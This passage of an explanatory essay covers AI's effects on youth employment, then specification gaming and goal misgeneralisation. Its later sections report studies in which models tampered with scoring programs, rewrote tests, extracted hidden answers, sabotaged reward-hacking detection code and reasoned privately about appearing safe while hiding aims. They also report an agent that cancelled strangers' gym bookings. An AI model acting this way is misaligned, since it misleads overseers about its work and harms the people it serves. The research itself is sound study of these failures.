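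Economists have an answer based on comparative advantage. Even if AI were better than people at everything, computing power would still be scarce, so it would make sense to use it where AI's lead was greatest and leave the rest to people. This means some work would remain, but not that it would pay enough to live on. The warners' argument has a gap too, since plenty of work is physical, and a displaced accountant could become an electrician. But if a great many accountants did so, electricians' pay would presumably fall.

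Bessen's framework covers the case in which machines completely replace people in an occupation. Demand then no longer matters, he writes, "because there isn't any demand for humans". In 2018 he limited his analysis to the next 10 or 20 years because AI still failed badly at many things people do. It fails at fewer of them now, so his conclusion is less secure than it was then.

### Two forecasts and what became of them

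In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Machine-learning researchers helped them label 70 occupations as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model to extend those labels to 702 occupations, using the dexterity, creativity and social skill each required.

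By 2025 American employers had over 20 million more people on their payrolls than in 2013. Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" is not over yet, however, and they said they were estimating what machines could do, not how many jobs would disappear. Many people who quoted their 47 per cent figure left that out. Frey and Osborne also assessed each occupation as a whole. When Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) looked at the tasks that individual workers reported doing, they put only 9 per cent of jobs at high risk.

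Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has held up less well than their headline number. They gave construction labourers an 88 per cent chance of automation and software application developers about 4 per cent. Current measures of exposure to language models put software developers near the top and construction labourers near the bottom. Experts in 2013 expected creative and analytical work to be automated last, which is a reason for caution about today's lists of safe jobs.

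Hinton made a bolder forecast in 2016, when he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, about 48 per cent higher than in 2015.

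AI did become good at reading scans. But most of the approved programs looked for one kind of finding in one kind of image, and often did worse in hospitals that hadn't supplied their training data. Regulators and insurers were also reluctant to let software make a diagnosis alone. One study that Mousa cites found that radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images, and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors. Demand for scans kept growing too. In terms of the bookkeeper example, software took over part of one task while customers wanted more of the product.

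Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may turn out to be right about the direction, but medical students who avoided radiology on his advice in 2016 would have missed a decade of very high pay.

### Amodei's warning and the replies to it

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. The next day, Axios' *AI is keeping recent college grads out of work* (2025) covered an analysis of unemployment data by the forecasting firm Oxford Economics. Matthew Martin, an economist at the firm, thought it was "some of the first evidence" of such losses.

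*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) collects the replies of other executives. Huang called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". Andreessen said that companies were using AI as a scapegoat for cuts they wanted to make anyway, because AI wasn't good enough to do those jobs until December 2025. His argument defends AI's record up to 2025 but leaves open what happens now that AI is better. Altman said he had expected AI to displace more workers by now than it has.

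Economists have mostly objected that the evidence is thin. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

### The 19 per cent gap

The best-known evidence on Amodei's side comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), which they updated in August 2026. They used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Their sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at firms they could follow every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how much language models could affect each occupation's tasks.

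Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nothing comparable among older workers. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent, and the researchers found no sign of job losses across the economy. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

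The most suggestive result is that young people's employment fell in occupations where users commonly hand tasks over to AI, but did not fall in the same way where they work alongside it. The distinction comes from data Anthropic publishes on how people use its model Claude. The result fits Brynjolfsson's earlier argument in *The Turing Trap*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that language models can replace textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, more easily than knowledge from experience.

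There is good reason to doubt that AI caused the whole gap. In occupation-level estimates, young workers' employment in the most exposed group of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. The difference shrank to 9 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates. AI may affect graduate jobs precisely because they rely on formal education, so it is hard to know which figure to prefer.

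Exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic, so some of their later decline only reversed that boom. But the decline continued for more than three years after they had returned to their old level. The payroll sample may also be unusual. From 2022 to 2024 it showed a 13-point gap between the most and least exposed groups, while a large national survey showed a gap of about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

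### Was it remote work?

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame remote work instead. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners who work from home, so the spread of remote work makes experienced people more attractive to hire. Remote work also affects mostly the same occupations as AI. The rankings of occupations by exposure to each have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the rankings are identical. A study that measures only one of them can therefore easily attribute the other's effects to it.

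Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. AI exposure and remote work, each considered alone, predicted a sizeable fall in the share of new hires who were junior. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that by 2025 the share of new hires who were senior rather than junior had risen by about five percentage points among financial analysts relative to carpenters, whose work is hard to do from home.

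The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, in the newsletter forklightning, reports that junior workers' share of new hires in the four countries fell by about 5 percentage points between 2019 and the release of ChatGPT.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried the same control on their payroll data, and it lowered their estimate only from 18 points to 15. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people cannot easily do from home. They suspect that the two studies disagree mainly because Lambert and Schindler relied on online professional profiles and job advertisements. Defining "junior" by role instead of age may also matter.

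Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) describes research on pay by the economist Joshua Mask. He found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earned less than those in other occupations, but he found no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

Remote work explains the start of the decline better than AI does. But remote work alone is a less convincing explanation for a gap that was still widening in June 2026, several years after the big shift to working from home. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects of AI on employment, and their data end in 2025, just before the earliest date at which even Andreessen thinks AI could do some of these jobs.

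### Graduates in the summer of 2026, and results from abroad

If Amodei is right, new graduates should be among the first to suffer. Fairlie and Wu therefore used the American government's monthly household survey to look at graduates aged 22 to 25 from June to August 2026, when many were seeking their first job. Their unemployment rate did not spike compared with the previous four summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one. Including them made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

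The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment rose over three years among young Americans both with and without degrees. Since young workers without degrees are much less likely to have AI-exposed jobs, the institute doubts that AI is driving the increase.

These findings are compatible with the payroll data, because AI could be closing off some careers without leaving many more young people out of work. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but ends up managing a shop is not unemployed. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses, and total employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent.

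Studies published abroad in autumn 2026 disagree in much the same way. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports figures that Germany's ifo Institute released in November. Bertheau (2026), in *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes*, discusses a French study that he and four colleagues published in October. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* covers Statistics Canada research that uses data up to August 2026.

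| Country | Young people in exposed jobs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | full-time employment at ages 20–24 down 14 per cent since the third quarter of 2022 | employment at all ages in the most exposed jobs up 1.8 per cent |
| France | permanent hires at ages 21–29 down 28.3 per cent since late 2022 | down 7.5 per cent in the least exposed jobs |
| Canada | hiring rate at ages 15–29 down from 3.2 to 3.0 per cent since 2022 | down from 4.0 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with low exposure |

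The German and French figures are similar to the American ones, but in Canada hiring fell more in the jobs that AI affects least. Eurofound, a European Union agency, found that hiring in occupations that use AI heavily had slowed by similar proportions for younger and older workers.

The French study also gives a reason to be cautious about the hiring figures. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that fewer employment contracts were ending in France, and that total employment at firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. When fewer people leave their jobs, employers have fewer vacancies to fill, which hurts first-time job seekers most, whether or not AI is involved.

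### How many firms use AI

AI could have displaced many workers only if many employers were using it. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* notes that only 3.7 per cent of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, when a Census Bureau survey first asked. By then, recent graduates' position in the job market had been worsening for years.

The Census Bureau's survey counts a small bakery and a large bank as one firm each, so it is a poor guide to how many workers AI affects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research from 2024 and 2025 that looked at workers instead and found that nearly half of US workers were using AI. Firms can also cut hiring because of what they expect AI to do, before they use it much.

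NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the financial software company Ramp and the workforce research company Revelio Labs. At the firms that spent the most on AI, the number of entry-level employees grew by 12 per cent in the two years after they adopted it. Humlum cites this as evidence against the idea that AI is keeping young people out of work. But fast-growing firms can afford both more software and more staff, and nobody knows how many beginners the heaviest spenders would have hired without AI. The three economists NPR interviewed, including Humlum, disagree about how much AI has affected employment so far, but all believe that a major shift is under way.

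## Why would a machine do what it is told rather than what is meant?

Safety warners worry that a machine could carry out an instruction very competently and produce a result that even the person who gave the instruction hates. This differs from the harm done when an employer replaces staff with software, because the employer usually gets what it wanted, even if the staff suffer.

### Literal-minded magic

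Wiener drew his 1960 warning about this partly from stories, because he had noticed how often magic in them grants requests literally. The sorcerer's apprentice makes a broom carry water and almost drowns because he doesn't know the charm that stops it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery. Wiener's own, more plausible example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier.

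Wiener limited the warning to machines that act too fast, or too irrevocably, for people to interfere. The makers of such a machine, he wrote, had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He didn't think an off switch was enough, since the operator also has to know when to use it. He compared an operator who doesn't know to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work well but who falls over because they send back no information about their position. In a 1964 passage quoted by The Marginalian (2019), he was still writing about handing decisions to "an inexorable magic or an inexorable machine" that has to be asked the right questions in advance.

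Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, illustrates the problem with the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. In a 2014 comment for the website Edge, Russell wrote that if a system optimises something that depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the outcome very bad.

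In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner uses a wheelchair, and his mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so he identifies her with a photograph and asks for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

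The owner could go on adding exceptions, but each one rules out only the disasters he has thought of. He cares about his mother's life, her health and her state of mind, and to a lesser extent about the family dog. A human rescuer shares most of these values and would never consider blowing up the house. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He also gave the device a button for users to press when they regret a wish, but it doesn't help. The device favours futures in which nobody presses the button, and a burning beam kills the owner as he reaches for it.

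The Outcome Pump is an extreme case. It searches every future that physics allows and has no preference for ordinary ones, whereas a real system searches far fewer options and often starts from examples of what people do. The essay shows why giving a very powerful optimiser a short description of a goal can be dangerous, but not how powerful an optimiser has to be before the danger becomes serious.

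### Ten units of effort

An objective is the measurable target that a system is built or trained to pursue. It is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer really wants. Suppose a parcel company uses software to divide ten units of its drivers' effort between speed, *s*, and care, *c*. The company values both, and each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. But it measures only speed. What it values (*V*) and what the software maximises (*U*) are then

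$$V = \sqrt{s} + \sqrt{c}, \qquad U = s, \qquad s + c = 10$$

| Speed | Care | Proxy *U* | True value *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

For the first few steps the software does what the company hoped, and the managers would reasonably call it a success. After the even split, every further gain in speed makes the company worse off. Losing the last unit of care does the most harm, leaving the company worse off by 0.84, compared with only 0.24 for the unit before it. The managers would see none of this in their figures, because *U* rises by one each time.

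*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves general results about situations like this one. In its model, a person values many attributes of the world, the machine's proxy covers only some of them, and limited resources mean that they can't all increase forever. If the machine's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. This is because if any care were left, the machine could give up a little of it for a little more speed, so it wouldn't have finished optimising.

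That isn't necessarily a disaster, since the lowest possible value of something may be quite tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also worked out when the losses have no limit. Write *x* for a state of the world and *R*(*x*) ≤ 0 for the requirement that resources allow it. For every level of value *u*, the set

$$\{x : R(x) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(x) \ge u\}$$

has to be compact, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. This tends to hold when people get less and less from each extra unit of everything they value. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, a machine that keeps optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually take the person below whatever level of value they care to name.

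The parcel company example doesn't meet the condition about how far an omitted attribute can fall, because care can't drop below zero. *V* therefore never falls below 3.16. If drivers could save time by running people over, care would in effect become negative and the loss could keep growing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to software that recommends posts and videos. They imagine a designer who values advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer will be tempted to leave well-being out of the proxy. In their simulation, total value eventually fell no matter which two of the four attributes the proxy included.

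These theorems are about a machine that pursues a fixed proxy to the limit, and about a proxy that gives some valued things no weight at all. They don't show that any imperfect objective leads to catastrophe, though safety warners sometimes talk as if they did. The distinction matters when the argument turns to language models.

### What happens if people can step in

A manager who watched the parcels as well as the figures could stop the software at the even split. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a version of this remedy in which a person checks the world at regular intervals and gives the machine a new proxy made up of whatever matters most at that point. Each step then makes things better, provided that the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for the person to react. If the machine might waste resources, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to turn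 it off at once.

They also consider a machine that leaves everything outside its proxy unchanged, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. They admit that such a machine is difficult to build, because it must avoid disturbing a huge number of things that nobody has listed. In the model, combining the two remedies would eventually reach the best possible outcome.

This strengthens Wiener's point about speed. A bad objective is dangerous mainly when people can't revise it in time, either because the machine is too fast or because they don't notice the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the machine must not obstruct the person's attempts to change its proxy. Much of the disagreement between safety warners and supporters of the normal-technology view is about whether people will keep the ability to make such changes.

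Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that contracts between people almost never cover every contingency. A removal man paid by the box will still walk around a vase that his contract doesn't mention, because he knows what his customer would say and what a court might decide. Law, custom and ordinary decency fill in the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI researchers to work on machines that can use these as people do, which seems more promising than trying to write a complete contract.

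### Three failures under one slogan

The saying "machines do what they are told, not what is meant" conflates three problems with different causes. One is a wrong objective, as at the parcel company. The designer leaves something out of the objective, and the system pursues what remains.

Another reason is that a machine can misread a request. A user asks an assistant to "clean up" a folder, meaning sort the files, and the assistant deletes them. The developers' training objective could be good and the assistant could be trying to help, but the request was ambiguous and the assistant chose the wrong reading. People misread one another this way every day, and the usual remedy is to listen more carefully or to ask before doing anything irreversible.

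The third problem, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation, is that a system can learn the wrong goal from its training. Training rewards behaviour, but it doesn't write a goal into the system directly. If two goals would have earned the same rewards during training, the system may learn either, and its developers may not find out which until circumstances change.

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI player on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the player for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the player still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned identical rewards, and the player had learned something closer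 to "go to the right". The researchers made the failure rarer by putting the coin in random places in some of the training levels.

The AI player was given a correct and complete objective but learned the wrong lesson in training, so it did neither what it was told nor what its makers meant. A wrong lesson is harder to guard against than a wrong objective because developers can't find it by checking the objective. Varied training helps if they can guess in advance in which situations the intended and learned goals would lead to different behavior, as they easily could with the coin.

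In the same year Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described a more worrying example. An AI player had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow a partner that knew the order. It learned to follow its partner, because that always worked in training. When the researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the AI player still followed it and kept collecting penalties.

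Both experiments used small systems in artificial worlds. They prove that a correct objective isn't enough, but they can't show how often a much larger system, trained on far more varied material, would learn the wrong lesson about something important.

### Wouldn't an intelligent machine know better?

Many people's first reaction to these stories is that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to know what its makers meant. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes this objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He thinks the warners imagine a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains but so dim that it causes havoc through a basic misunderstanding. In his view, intelligence includes working out what a speaker intends and balancing conflicting goals. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, similarly doubts that anyone could separate general intelligence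 from the common sense and values that come with it in people.

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore goes further and calls such doomsday scenarios logically incoherent. The title refers to a popular example in which a machine told to make people happy puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in pleasure. Loosemore argues that a machine this confused about happiness would be just as confused about everything else, so it would never become powerful.

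In a public exchange with Russell on Facebook in 2019, LeCun objected that designers would have to be incompetent to build a powerful machine without a way to add to its objective when it misbehaved. He compared these additions to the laws and education that restrain people's natural drives. LeCun relies on the remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse, so he also needs their assumptions, above all that people notice the misbehaviour in time and that the machine doesn't resist correction.

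The standard reply to Pinker and Loosemore is that a machine can understand a wish without wanting to fulfil it. A good con artist understands what his victims want and uses that knowledge to rob them. In this dispute, a machine's "wants" are whatever its choices reliably steer towards, so the reply doesn't depend on machines having feelings.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the reply its best-known form in his 2013 essay "The Genie Knows, But Doesn't Care". He argued that programmers give goals to an early, fairly stupid version of the machine, which then improves itself. The later version may understand its makers' intentions better than they do, but it will judge every possible change to itself by the goals it already has, and those goals give it no reason to adopt better ones. When the programmers write the early version,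 they can't ask the superintelligence how to do it, because the superintelligence doesn't exist yet.

Bensinger argued that even if programmers told an early version of the machine to adopt their real values as soon as it understands them, they would have to write that instruction in code too, using some definition of "real values". If the definition is slightly wrong, the machine will adopt the wrong values.

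MIRI's 2017 research agenda offered a comparison with evolution. People have learned that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but this hasn't made them disgusted by contraceptives. The comparison is imperfect, since natural selection never trained anyone to follow instructions, but it does show that a highly intelligent creature can understand the "purpose" of the process that shaped it without being motivated to serve it.

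This reply refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees good behaviour, but it doesn't show that intelligent machines will behave badly in practice. Pinker could fairly say that engineers building a useful product will train it to act on what it understands. Greater ability doesn't automatically correct a wrong objective, however. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a study of how the law of agency applies to AI, quotes a 2022 finding by Alexander Pan and colleagues that more capable systems often scored higher on a flawed proxy for the goal and lower on the goal itself. Pan's systems couldn't read a request or ask what anyone meant, so the finding is weaker evidence about the assistants people use now.

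### Did language models weaken the old case?

When Bensinger wrote, researchers often imagined that programmers would specify a powerful machine's goals by hand. Developers of language models instead first train a model on an enormous amount of human writing, from which it learns a great deal about what people mean and value, and only then train it to behave as an assistant.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that MIRI's researchers should think alignment is easier than they used to. He said they had never claimed that a superintelligence would fail to understand people, but had expected two difficulties: producing an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does, and making a machine care about that function. Barnett thought the first difficulty had largely gone by 2023,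 because anyone could describe a situation to GPT-4 and get a reasonable judgement of it.

Barnett also emphasised that GPT-4 not only understands what a user intends but usually does it, even when the request is poorly worded. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI had described Mickey Mouse's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a broom told to fill a cauldron floods the room, and called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at tasks like that. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that the two of them hadn't expected AI to handle language this well before it matched people at science.

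The parcel company shows why this matters. Suppose its managers use a language model to help write the objective, and the model reminds them about care. They include it but get the balance wrong, counting speed twice as heavily as they should:

$$U = 2\sqrt{s} + \sqrt{c}$$

The software now chooses eight units of speed and two of care, so *V* is 4.24, about 5 per cent below the best possible result. When the objective left out care, *V* was 29 per cent below the best. An objective that covers everything imperfectly can be far safer than one that covers a single thing precisely, and the theorem about unlimited losses doesn't apply to it. Developers already do something similar when they train models partly on other models' judgements of their answers.

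But a model's judgement is also a proxy, and a system that optimises hard against it may find answers that the judge wrongly scores highly. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested this in 2022 by training language models to score well with a learned judge, using a larger judge to stand in for people's real preferences. As training went on, the larger judge's score rose and then fell, much as *V* did in the original parcel example. So Barnett's point is strong for moderate optimisation but less reassuring for a system that searches very hard.

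Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into the AI's predictions about the world. He said that at no point since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He thinks prediction is straightforward in theory but shaping preferences is hard, and that the complexity of human values makes it harder because there is more to get right. In May 2024 he added a note to the top of his 2007 essay, protesting that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that the essay is about how much has to go into what a superintelligence values, not what it could understand.

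Yudkowsky is right about his essay, in which the Outcome Pump has no mind. But this doesn't answer Barnett, who had explicitly said he wasn't accusing MIRI of thinking AI wouldn't understand people. His narrower claim, that it has become much easier to state what people value in a form a machine can use, seems correct. He left open the separate problem of making a machine care about those values.

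One commenter on Barnett's post objected that a machine could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered what was good. That would take very little code, and nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Others replied that a stranger lacks the context and is far too slow to consult about every decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. This answer is convincing about access to good judgement, but it leaves open whether the system will act on that judgement.

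Some participants also questioned whether anyone can tell prediction from preference in a language model. If developers can train a model to stop flattering its users, that may be evidence of what it prefers, or only of which words it produces. People who treat behaviour as evidence of preferences are encouraged by how language models have behaved so far. Yudkowsky's side finds little reassurance in this behaviour, because they expect models to behave well in ordinary conditions whether or not the underlying preferences are sound.

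Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, deny that AI has the understanding Barnett describes. They write that it cannot yet grasp the unstated context of a request. One of their examples is an agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. They propose to measure such behaviour with a "genie coefficient", the distance between what an agent does and what the person meant.

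The measure would be useful, because a user cares about the result whatever caused it. But the gym booking is weak evidence of poor understanding. Most current models would very probably say no if asked directly whether it is acceptable to cancel strangers' reservations. The agent may have known this and booked the class anyway, which would make it an example of Bensinger's problem, and better language skills wouldn't fix that problem.

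Vojta Kovarik, another participant in the 2023 discussion, accepted that language models already care about people's preferences in some sense, but doubted that they would continue to if given much more power and left to run for a long time. He said he would be more optimistic if he saw a model that users couldn't trick into breaking its rules, even without separate filters on its inputs and outputs.

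## Do today's AI systems pursue the letter of a task against its purpose?

In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI player on CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a player with a high score would also race well. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which Amodei co-wrote while he worked at OpenAI, reports that the AI player instead found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

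This is specification gaming, which means meeting the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Researchers usually call it reward hacking when an automatic score is used to train or test the system. The boat had the same problem as the parcel company's software. But the boat example can't settle the argument about intelligent machines, because its AI player had no concept of a race, whereas today's language models can explain what races and cheating are.

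### "No", ten times out of ten

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports on tests in which the research group METR gave recent models long programming and AI research tasks. In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write code that did a calculation very fast. It submitted code that looked up the correct answer, which the scoring software had already worked out, and it also interfered with the timing. In another task, o3 replaced the scoring program's result with a perfect score.

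How often o3 did this depended on the task. It cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on METR's broad collection of tasks, but in about 30 per cent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On one of those problems, it cheated at some point in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program, or because the problems were harder. The true rates could be higher, since METR's methods for finding suspicious runs missed some.

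After o3 had planned its trick with the fast calculation, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. In ten runs of this test, o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks o3 reliably answered that its behaviour was what the user wanted, so misunderstanding may explain part of the cheating, but it can't explain all of it. Pinker objected that a clever machine would work out what people meant, but o3 planned the trick even though it could recognise, when asked, that this wasn't what the user intended.

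METR also varied the instructions on one task, running each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, reproduces the results. The model planned to cheat in 80 per cent of runs under the original instructions, 80 per cent when asked not to cheat, and 95 per cent when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. When told that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, it still planned to cheat in 70 per cent of runs. The small differences could easily be due to chance, but none of the wordings came close to solving the problem.

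People who attempt METR's tasks earn more for higher scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models do. People also have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did, so this comparison slightly understates how often people cheat.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Researchers often struggle to tell cheating from an ingenious solution. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They took programming tasks from two established collections and altered the automatic tests to contradict the written description. For example, the description might specify a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. They told the models to follow the description and not to modify the tests. A model that follows these instructions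 fails the tests, so any pass counts as cheating.

When a single test in each task was altered, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks from real software projects but only 2.9 per cent of the short programming puzzles. Some models rewrote the tests. Others added special rules for the exact cases being tested, or made the program give different answers depending on how many times it had run.

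Zhong and colleagues also found that GPT-5's cheating depended on what else they told it. These figures come from tasks in which two tests contradict each other:

| Tasks | Instructions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short puzzles | loose | 92 per cent |
| Short puzzles | strict: stop and explain if a test is wrong | 1 per cent |
| Real software projects | loose | 66 per cent |
| Real software projects | strict | 54 per cent |
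| Real software projects | strict, with a way to hand the task to a person | 9 per cent |

The 92 per cent figure is less damning than it looks, because the loosest instructions told the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests. No program could do both, so the model had to disobey one of the two instructions. The 54 per cent figure is harder to excuse, because the strict instructions told the model what to do about a faulty test.

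Offering a model an acceptable way to give up seems to work better than forbidding it to cheat. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a task for human attention, o3's cheating rate fell from 49 to 12 per cent, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. METR's request not to cheat may have had so little effect because o3 had no acceptable alternative when it was stuck. But METR used a different task, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

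### Can learning to cheat make a model worse in other ways?

A programmer can usually catch a faked test by running the program. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic investigated a more serious possibility in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be cheated on. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

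It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a project to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. When they asked neutral questions about its goals, in about half of its answers it reasoned privately about appearing safe while hiding other aims. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, as Rogero explains, so a company that tested only the chats would have thought it had fixed the problem.

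The remedy, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, was to add a line to the model's instructions during training saying that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated almost all the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Their explanation is that a model learns to break rules more generally when it cheats against its instructions, but not when it cheats with permission. Rogero cautions that how the method works is poorly understood and that later research found gaps in it.

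MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately taught the model how to cheat, so their experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce the same result. Still, it gives developers a good reason to fix flawed tests before training models on them, even if the cheating looks harmless.

### One model, three time horizons

Cheating also makes it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

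METR's estimate then depended on what it did with those runs:

| A run with cheating counts as | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| a failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| nothing, because METR discards it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| a success | over 270 hours | beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably |

An invented example shows how the gap arises. Suppose a model attempts ten 30-hour tasks. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 per cent and its time horizon is probably below 30 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 per cent and the horizon is well above 30 hours. Discarding the five cheating attempts gives a rate of three out of five, or 60 per cent, but halves the data.

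Counting cheating attempts as failures probably understates what a model can do, because it may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them removed all of METR's data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

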